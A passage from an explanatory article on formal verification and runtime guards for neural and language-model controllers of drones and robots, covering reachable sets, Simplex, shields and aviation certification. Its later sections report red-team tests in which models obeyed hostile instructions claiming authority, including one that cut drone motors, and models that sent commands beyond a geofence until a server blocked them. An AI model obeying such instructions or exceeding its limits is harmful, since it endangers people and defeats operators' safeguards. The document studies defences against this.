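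The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, while α,β-CROWN did so once and answered 3,164 questions correctly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they wrote it mostly by prompting an AI.

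Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change from one computer to another. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that an independent program can check. Until then, an engineer who relies on a verdict would do well to check it with a second tool.

### Following the network and the vehicle together

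To make a claim about a whole flight, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of the vehicle and calculate the *reachable set*, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after a given time.

Suppose a drone flies along a line towards a wall at 10 metres. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre. In each one-second step, the network moves it half of the remaining distance to a target at 8 metres, and the wind shifts it by up to 0.1 metres either way. If *x* is the position, *x*′ the position one step later and *w* the effect of the wind, then

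*x*′ = *x* + ½(8 − *x*) + *w* = ½*x* + 4 + *w*

The lowest position after one step is ½ × 0 + 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 and the highest is ½ × 1 + 4 + 0.1 = 4.6. Repeating the calculation gives the middle column of this table:

| Step | Network and drone together | Network's output bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.9 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 5.1 |
| 2 | 5.85 to 6.4 | 4.75 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.83 to 7.3 | 4.9 to 9.23 |
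| 4 | 7.31 to 7.75 | 4.19 to 10.88 |

The right-hand column comes from a cruder calculation, which first finds the range of the network's commands and then adds it to the range of positions. The result includes impossible cases, such as a drone that is already close to the wall but receives the command meant for one further back. By step 4 the set extends past the wall, so the verifier raises a false alarm about a safe controller. This wastes time, but a set that is too large can never hide a real collision, as one that is too small could.

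Verifiers have done such calculations on more realistic systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2019 study of an emergency braking controller that had learned by trial and error, and an annual competition for networks that control simulated machines. The result always depends on the model of the machine. For example, if gusts move the drone by 0.5 metres instead of 0.1, the table above no longer covers its flight.

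Cameras make the task much harder, because a picture contains thousands of numbers and no simple formula relates them to the drone's position. The LinearizeNN problems avoid this with a second network that generates a picture of the taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one, with only four inputs. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera may capture others, such as one with a puddle reflecting the sun.

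### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachable sets have to be calculated afresh for each step, while a *barrier certificate* can cover a flight of any length with one inequality. It uses a function *h* that measures a safety margin. The margin must be negative in every unsafe state and at least zero at the start, and it must satisfy

*h*(*x*′) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(*x*)

The terms have these meanings:

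- *x* is the current state and *h*(*x*) the current margin.
- *x*′ is the state one step later, after the network's command and any wind that the model allows, so *h*(*x*′) is the next margin.
- γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. It is the largest share of the margin that the vehicle may use up in one step.

The inequality must hold for every state whose margin is zero or more. A margin that starts at zero or more then never becomes negative, so the vehicle never enters an unsafe state.

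For the drone, *h*(*x*) = 8.2 − *x* works. The wall is at 10 metres, where *h* is −1.8, and the drone starts with a margin of at least 7.2. The highest possible next position is ½*x* + 4.1, so the next margin is at least 8.2 − ½*x* − 4.1 = ½(8.2 − *x*), which is half the current margin. The inequality therefore holds with γ = ½, and the drone never passes 8.2 metres.

Finding *h* is usually the hard part. For a vehicle that can brake, a natural choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the braking distance *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the vehicle's speed and *a* is its maximum deceleration. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compares these two distances for a rover to determine when a simple braking controller can still prevent a collision.

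A *Lyapunov certificate* proves progress towards a target. It uses a function *V* that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Without wind, the drone's distance from its target, *V*(*x*) = |8 − *x*|, halves at each step, so it satisfies all three conditions. With wind, the distance is certain to shrink only while it exceeds 0.2 metres. For continuous motion, a barrier plays the role of the delivery script's invariant, and a Lyapunov function plays the role of its count of undelivered parcels.

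Engineers now often train a second network to act as *h* or *V* and use a verifier to check the inequality. One set in the 2026 competition does this for simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools decided all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In the LSNC-ReLU set, a small network replaces the quadrotor's physics, so a proof applies only to that approximation, and engineers need separate evidence of how closely it matches a real quadrotor.

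### Statistical bounds from conformal prediction

When nobody can write a reliable model of an error, *conformal prediction* can estimate a bound from recorded cases. Suppose a drone's camera software estimates the distance to an obstacle on 99 flights, and an engineer records the largest error from each flight. The 95th smallest of these errors is 0.8 metres. If the next flight is under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors, so the probability that it is at most 0.8 metres is at least 95 per cent. A planner can therefore add a margin of 0.8 metres around every obstacle.

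If the errors from *n* recorded cases are ranked from smallest to largest and the acceptable failure rate is α, the bound is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method doesn't depend on how the software works, so it applies to a network of any size. However, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 recorded flights, and a rate of 5 per cent is far too high for collisions with people.

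The rate is also an average. If one flight in six takes place at dusk, a bound that holds for 99 per cent of daylight flights but only 75 per cent of dusk flights would still have an overall rate of 95 per cent. Zheng and colleagues mention research on bounds that vary with the vehicle's state, which could reduce this problem.

Because the engineer recorded the largest error of each flight, the 95 per cent applies to the whole flight. If she had recorded single estimates, it would apply to each estimate, and in a flight with 20 independent estimates, the chance that at least one exceeded its bound would be 64 per cent. If a new planner sends the drone closer to obstacles, the old flights no longer represent the new ones, so she has to collect fresh data.

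### Filtering a language model's commands

Reachable sets can also protect a robot from a planner that nobody can analyse. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, let GPT-4o choose a wheeled robot's speed and turning rate. Each prompt contains the robot's position and heading, its distance readings and the distance to the goal, and the model replies with commands for the next three or five steps. The filter then works as follows:

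1. It calculates a reachable set for each step of the plan.
2. If no set touches an obstacle, the robot carries out the first command and asks the model for a new plan.
3. If a set does touch an obstacle, the filter changes the commands little by little in the direction that moves the set away from it.
4. If that fails within the time available, the robot returns to its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

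The filter predicts the robot's next position from recorded data rather than a handwritten model. To collect the data, Hafez and colleagues drove the robot for 600 steps in an empty space and recorded what each command did. The filter adds margins to its predictions for noise, for the largest misfit between prediction and record, and for the gaps between recorded cases. The margin for gaps is *L*δ/2, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the outcome changes with the robot's state and command, and δ measures how far any situation can be from the nearest recorded one.

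Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe. The proof holds whatever GPT-4o outputs, even random numbers. It assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, that it can always brake to a stop within a known number of steps, that the noise has a known limit, and that the records are sufficient to bound *L* and δ.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful even in the experiments. An estimate of *L* from 600 steps could be too low, because the steepest change may lie between two recorded cases. The simulated robot measured distances along beams five degrees apart, which puts them almost 9 centimetres apart at one metre. A thin table leg could stand between two beams, and the filter cannot avoid an obstacle that the robot has not detected.

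In simulation, the filter needed 0.04 seconds for three obstacles and three steps, and 0.22 seconds for five obstacles and ten steps. Both times are fast enough to keep up with GPT-4o, which the researchers estimated could send at most 1.5 plans per second. They report no collisions. The robot could pass within 10 centimetres of obstacles, while a simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed 50 centimetres and still did not prevent every collision. In the laboratory, a small model car also reached its goal among several boxes while ten cameras tracked its position.

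The paper does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The robot may also have moved very slowly. The analysis limits its speed to 0.1 metres per second in the first step and 0.5 in later ones. If the lower limit applies to every new plan, the robot would rarely have exceeded 0.1 metres per second.

The theorem guarantees safety but does not guarantee reaching the destination. Whether GPT-4o found a workable plan sometimes depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers told it to use a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second because it otherwise tended to answer with zero.

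### Why nobody can prove a large language model safe

Proving that the language model never gives a dangerous command would be more satisfying, but its size is one obstacle. Language models are *transformers*, networks that relate every part of their input to every other part. The two transformers in the competition's ViT set have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Other sets also contain image-processing transformers, in networks of up to 68 million parameters. The smallest language model that Nie and colleagues used with VeBot has about 8 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest of these networks.

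Deciding what the proof should cover is a more basic difficulty. The inputs to ACAS Xu are five numbers, each with a range, but there is no range between the words "left" and "right". One set of competition problems converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around several rewordings of the same sentence. The tools then try to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the model that does the conversion, and an unusual rewording may fall outside the box.

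A rule for the outputs is no easier to write, because it would have to refer to the world as well as the text. "Go to point (3, 2)" is safe if the floor there is clear and dangerous if a child is sitting on it. A language model also produces its reply piece by piece, with each piece becoming part of the input for the next, so a verifier would have to follow dozens of passes through the network to check a single plan.

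Zheng and colleagues, in their research agenda of October 2026, call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote" and, for many open-ended tasks, "difficult even to specify". The agenda presents no experiments, but its 14 authors include Taylor Johnson, who develops network verifiers and helped organise the 2026 competition, so the judgement comes partly from within the field. Several of the authors also work on the alternative they recommend, which is a reason to read their case for it with some care.

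They propose instead to leave the model unverified and limit what its output can do. The system converts the output into an explicit form, such as a map of objects or a list of proposed actions, which ordinary programs check against rules. Their agenda starts with outputs that programs can already check, then moves to whole systems made of verified parts, and then to machines with guards that act during operation. Verifying language models directly comes last, beginning with small models that screen inputs or outputs.

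Some researchers are already working on verifying large GPT models without waiting for the earlier stages. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen titled *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, and α,β-CROWN can already handle some transformers. The disagreement is more about priorities than about the current state of the art, since Zheng and colleagues also consider such verification a valuable goal. A proof that small changes to a prompt leave the answer unchanged would not show that the answer is safe.

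### Scripts and their learned inputs

A generated script avoids most of these difficulties. The farmer's eight-line script has four paths, and a model checker can follow each one in a fraction of a second. Its rules concern places, charges and commands, which the script names. An operator who wants proofs should usually prefer a script when a language model can write one before the mission instead of choosing each step live.

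But the proof about the script that lands beside the gate assumed that `person_below` is correct, and its answer comes from a neural network that analyses camera pictures. Network verification can show that the detector's answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular picture change slightly, but not that the detector finds every person, because nobody can write a formula that defines which pictures contain one.

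Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the learned, symbolic and physical parts of a machine. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its list of objects, even flawless reasoning from that list can lead to an accident. They recommend that such software pass on its uncertainty and report when it can't determine an answer.

For the drone, `person_below` could return "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", and the script could hover unless the answer was "no". A model checker can prove that the script never starts to land when the answer is "unknown". The engineer still has to decide how low the detector's confidence must be before it returns "unknown", and she needs recorded flights to do this, including some over people in dark coats.

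## Guarding the machine while the script runs

A script that hovers until `person_below` returns "no" can still start landing the drone just before somebody walks under it. A crane can go up after the simulated flight, and a gust can push the drone off a route that passed every check. Some system must therefore monitor the flight and take over if it becomes dangerous, which engineers call *runtime assurance*.

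The idea is older than language models, and the unreliable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

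### The four parts of a guard

On the farmer's drone, a guard would involve these parts:

- The *unverified controller* proposes commands. Here it is the generated script, together with the motion planner that it calls.
- The *monitor* measures the drone's position, speed and charge, and predicts where the proposed command would lead.
- The *switching rule* determines from this prediction whether the command goes through, and when the script gets control back.
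- The *fallback controller* flies the drone in the meantime, for example by braking and hovering.

Hobbs and colleagues write the whole guard as a function that takes the machine's state and the desired command, *u*_des, and returns the command the machine carries out, *u*_act. The function must keep the machine within its limits and, as far as that allows, keep *u*_act close to *u*_des. It doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can verify it once and use it with every script a language model writes afterwards.

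The fallback controller can be very simple because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to offer the same functions as the controller it replaces. For example, a fallback that can only brake and hover can protect a drone whose script inspects cables.

### A way out after every command

A monitor that only checks whether the machine is breaking a rule now will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still in the *constraint set*, the states that currently break no rule. But it is outside the *safe set*, the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

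In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) turn this distinction into a condition on commands. A sequence of commands is *permanently safe* if, under every disturbance the model allows, the machine stays within its limits while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. A command is *recoverable* if a permanently safe sequence still exists after the machine carries out that command. A sound guard accepts only recoverable commands.

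The machine then stays safe at every step, regardless of the script's quality. It starts with a safe fallback, and each command the guard accepts leaves it with another. If the guard rejects a command, the machine uses the fallback it already has.

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 12 metres per second and can brake at 4 m/s². Braking begins 0.25 seconds after the sensor reading that calls for it, and until then the drone keeps its speed. Its stopping distance is

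*v*²/(2*a*) + *vt* = 144/8 + 12 × 0.25 = 18 + 3 = 21 metres

At 22 metres from the wall, the drone can still stop in time. If the script commands it to accelerate at 4 m/s², the drone does so for a quarter of a second before braking can begin. In that time it reaches 13 m/s and covers 3.125 metres, and braking takes another 169/8 = 21.125 metres. The total of 24.25 metres exceeds the 22 available, so the guard has to reject the command even though the drone's current state is safe.

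A guard that rejects every command is also sound, because a drone that never takes off can't collide with anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on *transparency*. If the script proposes only recoverable commands, and the software always finds a safe fallback when one exists, then the guard never interferes. Real software misses some fallbacks, so a real guard will sometimes stop a drone unnecessarily.

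### Why the language model has to stay outside the loop

At 12 m/s, waiting two seconds for a language model before braking would carry the drone another 24 metres and increase its stopping distance from 21 to 45 metres. If its sensor detects obstacles 21 metres away, the drone can fly at 12 m/s with the fast guard but would have to slow to 6.8 m/s with the model call.

Two seconds is a realistic figure. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected language models to simulated and real drones through a server that checks every command. MAVLink is the standard messaging protocol for open-source drones. They measured the following medians for eleven model configurations and for the server's safety checks:

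| Step | Median time | Distance flown at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks on one command | 0.12 ms | 1.4 mm |
| Decision by the fastest model | 0.65 s | 8 m |
| Decision by the slowest model | 3.05 s | 37 m |

Half of all decisions take longer than the median, so an engineer would have to plan for a worse delay than these.

The models were also poor at keeping time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked them to hold a drone steady for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that. The holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and mostly waited by making further calls to the server. A generated script avoids this problem because `hover(seconds=5)` leaves the timing to ordinary software.

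*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) describes a drone that flies on local software and calls a remote model only when the expected help justifies the delay and cost. According to the paper, safety filtering is much harder when the model outputs raw speeds or positions, which is another reason to confine scripts to a library of commands.

### Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

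The best-known form of runtime assurance is *Simplex*, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to Sha (2001). Engineers verify both the fallback controller and the switching rule before the machine runs. If the machine's equations and limits are linear, a standard calculation can produce both. Mehmood and colleagues write that no direct method exists for other machines. Engineers have to prove that the fallback can rescue the machine from every state in which the rule might activate the fallback, which is difficult for a drone among buildings.

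Black-Box Simplex replaces most of that proof with a calculation during the flight:

1. The script proposes a command, such as "continue at 12 m/s".
2. A backup planner, which nobody has verified, adds an ending, such as "brake for three seconds, then hover".
3. A decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the wind or the drone's response is uncertain, it calculates reachable sets.
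4. If the sequence is safe, the drone carries out the first command and stores the rest.
5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the drone carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The backup planner can therefore be wrong, slow or stuck in an endless loop without endangering the drone. Only the decision module and its model of the drone have to be right. The robot that Hafez and colleagues steered with GPT-4o uses the same principle when it returns to its previous safe plan.

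Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on 15 modelled F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. The neural networks steering the aircraft caused a collision when they ran on their own. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. Because these aircraft can't stop in the air as a drone can, their backup plans must end differently, for instance with the aircraft flying in circles that don't intersect.

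The prediction takes computing time on board. If the drone's computer can't finish it within the time limit, the guard rejects a command that may have been safe.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex takes control away from the script altogether. A *minimally invasive filter* changes only as much of the command as it has to. At each step, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖*u*_act − *u*_des‖, provided that the machine is still in the safe set after *u*_act

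For the drone above, the stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed towards a wall at each distance. It is 12 m/s at 21 metres, 8 m/s at 10 metres and 4 m/s at 3 metres. Suppose the drone is flying along a wall at 6 m/s, 3 metres from it, and the script commands an additional 6 m/s towards the wall. Simplex would stop the drone. A filter would limit its speed towards the wall to 4 m/s, then to less as the drone got closer, but leave its motion along the wall unchanged, so an inspection of the wall could continue.

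The nearest safe command can be useless for the task, as with PEACE's altitude limits. The script may also continue as if the drone had carried out the original command, and take its photograph from the wrong place. A filter should report every change to the script so that it can check whether its next step still makes sense.

### Shields built from temporal logic

Some rules concern the order of actions rather than distances, such as "after running fast, slow down at the next step." Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic and have software construct the guard, called a *shield*.

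The software treats the rules as a game between the shield and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings can produce any sensor reading the assumptions allow, and the shield then chooses an action. The shield wins if the rules are never broken. If the shield has a winning strategy, the software turns it into a table that gives a safe action for every combination of remembered state, sensor reading and proposed action. If no winning strategy exists, the engineers learn before the mission that nothing could enforce their rules.

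Schneider's halting monitors can only stop a program, but a shield also chooses actions, so it can enforce some rules that require progress, such as eventually returning to a walking gait after a disturbance.

| Design | What engineers verify beforehand | What happens to an unsafe command | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | fallback controller and switching rule | the fallback takes over | fallback is hard to prove safe |
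| Black-Box Simplex | decision module and model of the machine | a stored safe sequence takes over | heavy calculation in flight |
| Minimal filter | safe set and filter | the filter changes it slightly | the result may not suit the task |
| Shield from logic | rules and construction software | the shield substitutes a safe action | coarse description of the world |

### SafeTap on a four-legged robot

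*SafeTap*, a 2026 conference paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez, puts a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that specify the foot contacts, the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. Example rules limit the speed level to 3 on slippery ground and forbid jumping when the battery is low.

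They tested four versions of the robot in 480 runs per arrangement, each lasting 20 simulated seconds:

| Source of the instructions | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A planning model | 560 | 0 |
| A planning model that also reads explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

The zeros follow from how the shield is built. It enforces the rules in any surroundings that fit its assumptions, and the simulated surroundings do. For instance, the simulated slope never changes by more than two levels per step. The experiment therefore shows that the software works as designed, but not that a real robot would stay upright on ice. Rodríguez and Sánchez call it a first step and are working on hardware tests.

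The shield also slowed the robot. In a separate test with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are", it intervened at an average rate of 7 per cent, and the mean speed fell by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08. That drop is larger than the intervention rate suggests. If the speeds are levels from 0 to 15 and the shield changed 7 per cent of the commands, those changes alone could lower the mean by only about 1. Either the corrections also affected later commands, or the rate counts something other than single steps.

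Rodríguez and Sánchez report an average of 3.6 milliseconds per step for the model call, less than a hundredth of the fastest median in the drone study. A single 3.6-second call spread over the 1,000 steps of a run would give this average, but the model would then have chosen only one action per run. The shield's time of 0.1 milliseconds is believable because the shield mostly looks up an entry in a table.

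### Two guards for drones that take orders from a model

At a September 2025 workshop of the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), Harris (2025), in *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, presented a small drone with a language-model controller and a separate runtime assurance module. The demonstration had four scenarios:

- The drone respected no-fly zones that applied only at certain times.
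- It avoided another aircraft by turning east and then completed its mission.
- It searched an area under the control of a language model without entering a forbidden zone.
- It flew through a narrow air corridor while the module made many small corrections.

The slides report no violations but don't give the number of flights, the speeds or the distances. They explicitly name a language model as the controller only in the search scenario. Harris also co-founded SAIF Autonomy, which makes the module. The results are evidence that the arrangement can work on a drone, but they aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

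Harris's list of requirements from the exercise is more useful. Each recovery action needs a proof that it works for the type of violation it responds to. The guard should preserve the mission where it can, reach its decision within a fixed time, log the reason for each intervention, and avoid switching control back and forth. Repeated switching is a danger with a single threshold. If the guard brakes at 21 metres from a wall and returns control as soon as braking is no longer urgent, the script accelerates and the guard has to brake again. A common remedy is to return control only after the drone is much farther from the wall.

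Ramos Silva and Burke's server limits the drone's altitude, speed and position, and it has its own geofence in case the one in the autopilot is switched off. If the safety software fails, the server blocks the command. If measurements from the drone stop arriving, the server still accepts commands to land, hold position or return, but rejects commands to start the motors or fly on.

Two of the ten standard missions test safety. In one, the geofence mission, a user asks the model to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the fence. Each of the eleven model configurations received this request five times with each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62, they sent the command and the server blocked it, so no drone left the permitted area.

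The result shows that the models couldn't bypass the fence. It is weaker evidence for harder cases because every trial used the same distant target, which a simple comparison rejects. The researchers also sent a real drone a target 30 metres outside its fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and landed normally.

The other safety mission gives the model hostile instructions that claim special authority. The server blocked every command that exceeded a fixed limit. For some other dangerous actions, such as cutting the motors, it required only the model's confirmation, which some models gave. One configuration cut the motors in all ten trials, while the same model with its reasoning mode on refused every time. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that only the fixed limits held unconditionally. They propose confirming dangerous actions through a channel the model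 can't access. That is clearly the better design, because a safeguard shouldn't depend on approval from the controller it is meant to restrain.

They also wrote 29 tests in which a confused or hostile client misuses the server, and all 29 gave the intended result. They acknowledge that people who test their own guard can only try the attacks they think of.

### RoboGuard and rules that depend on the place

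Fixed limits can't express a rule such as "do not block an emergency exit", because the rule's meaning depends on the building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, a two-stage system that works out such rules at runtime.

In the first stage, a language model separate from the planner receives general safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings, and writes specific rules in temporal logic. In a building whose emergency exit is door 3, for example, the rule about exits could become G ¬*parked_at_door_3*. In the second stage, ordinary synthesis software checks the robot's plan against these rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the software changes it to comply while keeping as much of the user's request as possible. Otherwise, the plan goes through unchanged.

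RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under hostile instructions from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent, without reducing performance on safe tasks. It needs no new handwritten rules for each building. However, some unsafe plans still got through, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that a fixed geofence does. It also needs an accurate description of the surroundings, because no rule will protect door 3 if the description leaves it out.

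### What the monitor leaves out or measures wrongly

Tsai and Hariri observe that most runtime filters deal mainly with platform-level safety. Adding mission rules helps, but a guard enforces only the rules that somebody has thought of and written into it.

The monitor also depends on the accuracy of its measurements. Ramos Silva and Burke found that nearby electronics had warmed the barometer on one of their real drones. At take-off, air from the propellers cooled the sensor, which then registered a climb that wasn't happening. The autopilot descended to compensate, while every altitude display stayed steady. None of the autopilot, the server's safety checks or the language model detected the fault.

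A software error had a similar effect on the battery rules. The server's library describes the charge as a number between 0 and 1, but one autopilot returned 77.0 for a battery at 77 per cent. A rule that sends the drone home when the charge falls to 0.25 would never have triggered. The researchers found and corrected the error.

Margins work well for errors of known size. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the guard can brake at 23 metres instead of 21. Margins don't help against deliberate tampering. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that, to its knowledge, published guarantees assume the error is either zero or random, and an attacker's interference is neither. The monitor also can't simply rely on a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which *GURU* warns is least reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

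The best response is to add a second source of information that doesn't share the first's weaknesses, such as a laser rangefinder alongside the barometer. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues for a last line of defence outside software, where an attack on the software can't reach it. Ramos Silva and Burke took a similar precaution in their real flights, with a net around the flying area and a pilot who could cut the motors by radio.

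### When hovering or landing is dangerous

Hovering is not permanently safe for a battery-powered drone under Mehmood and colleagues' definition, because the battery runs out. A drone can stay landed indefinitely, but a guard that treats "hover, then land" as safe everywhere can cause an accident if the drone is above a road, a lake or a crowd.

An operator can reduce this risk by marking emergency landing sites before the flight. The guard then accepts a command only if the drone will still have enough charge to reach one of them. For example, a drone that uses 1 per cent of its battery every 100 metres needs at least 6 per cent when the nearest site is 600 metres away, plus a margin for wind. The choice of sites therefore limits the route, and the guard may reject the shortest path if it crosses a large lake. A marked site can still be occupied when the drone arrives, so the drone also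 needs a sensor to check the ground and enough charge to try another site.

Some situations, such as the dense traffic in Tsai and Hariri's simulation, may have no safe fallback. The practical remedy is to keep the machine out of such situations, which requires the guard to intervene earlier and more often.

### When the guard defeats the mission

Frequent intervention can keep the machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated missions, a small language model flew a drone to a hospital and then set its own geofence around the destination. The server enforced the new fence and refused every command that would have brought the drone home. The drone obeyed all its limits but failed its mission. A generated script should not be able to change the limits that apply to it, even to make them stricter.

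Telling the controller why the guard refused a command helps. SafeTap uses another language model to explain each correction to the planning model, which cut repeated unsafe proposals by 59 per cent. Ramos Silva and Burke's server reports which rule a command broke and suggests a fix. Of the ordinary missions with at least one rejected or failed call, the models still completed 46 of 67 with one autopilot and 39 of 74 with the other.

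A script written before take-off can't use an explanation from the guard unless it has a branch for it, so it makes sense to run the guard with the script in the simulator and count the interventions. If the guard has to brake ten times on a calm day, the script needs a better route. An operator who only checks that the simulated drone arrived safely would miss the problem.

### A language model inside the guard

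RoboGuard's results depend heavily on how well its language model reasons. When the model wrote the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the failure rate rose from 2.3 per cent to 12.8 per cent in one test and 25.7 per cent in another. The synthesis software can enforce a formula exactly, but it can't detect errors in it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) discusses two ways of combining language models with runtime monitors. Monitors can guard a system that a language model controls, or a language model can help with the monitoring, though it remains prone to error.

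Such a model can still be useful if its mistakes can't remove existing protections. The operator can keep the limits on altitude, position and collisions in ordinary code and allow the model only to add rules. If the model overlooks an emergency exit, the robot is no less safe than it was without the model. A person can also review the added rules before the mission, provided the surroundings don't change much afterwards.

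Adding a rule can also do harm, for instance by closing the only corridor the robot could retreat through. So before the guard adopts a new rule, it has to check that the robot still has a safe fallback under all the rules together.

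## What certification would require

An operator who is satisfied with a guard may still have to convince an aviation authority. *Certification* is a formal decision that a machine meets a set of standards, based on evidence that outsiders can inspect. In the existing process, engineers finish the software before anyone approves it, so the process is poorly suited to a script written a minute before take-off.

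### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

Hobbs and colleagues call a system *safety-critical* if its failure would cause death, damage to property or other unacceptable harm. Commercial aviation's target for the worst failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't demonstrate such a rate, because by the 3/*n* rule that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Authorities therefore also want evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software.

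For airborne software, this evidence usually follows DO-178C, a standard from 2011. It is still the current version, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page by its US publisher, RTCA. In the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, of meeting its rules. The circular was still on the FAA's list of guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, in March 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

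A safety assessment of the whole aircraft first establishes the worst effect that a failure of each function could have. That effect determines the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, usually with deaths and loss of the aircraft | every condition, shown to change a decision on its own |
| B | hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | every decision, in both directions |
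| C | major, with a heavy extra load on the crew or minor injuries | every statement |
| D | minor | no coverage target for the code |
| E | no effect on safety | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The standard has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. The level doesn't depend on the length of the code, so the farmer's eight lines might need little evidence for flights over his own field but a great deal for flights over a school playground.

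Wei and colleagues name ISO 26262 as the counterpart for road vehicles and IEC 61508 as the one for industrial systems, including machinery. ISO 26262 grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, and D is the strictest, whereas the strictest level in DO-178C is A. The ASIL also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

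### What DO-178C requires

Engineers start from written requirements and record which code and tests correspond to each one. Reviewers can also trace the links backwards to find code that serves no requirement, which is useful because a language model may add a function nobody asked for. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to carry out many of the checks.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a controller sends the drone home if the battery is below 30 per cent or the wind is above 10 metres per second. One test with a weak battery in calm air runs the command to fly home, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test with a full battery in calm air, so that the decision is false as well as true. Neither test would reveal a wind limit mistyped as 100. Level A requires a third test, with a full battery and a strong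 wind, to show that the wind can change the decision on its own. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant has to justify the method, state its assumptions and show that the proof applies to the software that will fly. Z3 once "proved" a false property of a steel-mill program because of a faulty translator, and that proof would not meet the last requirement. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary, and the FAA doesn't allow applicants to use the supplement without DO-178C.

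### Generated code that engineers can freeze

If a language model writes a landing controller during development, engineers can freeze that version, review it and install the same file on every drone. The FAA's circular has no separate rule for machine-written code, so in principle it can be approved like any other code. Wei and colleagues warn that accepting generated code with minimal review offers no path to certification, and they describe FORGE's proofs as only a step towards it.

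The model saves time on writing code, but most of the verification work remains, and some ways of using the model add to it. When someone changes approved software, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects and which checks to repeat. If the model rewrites a whole file to correct one line, this analysis becomes much larger.

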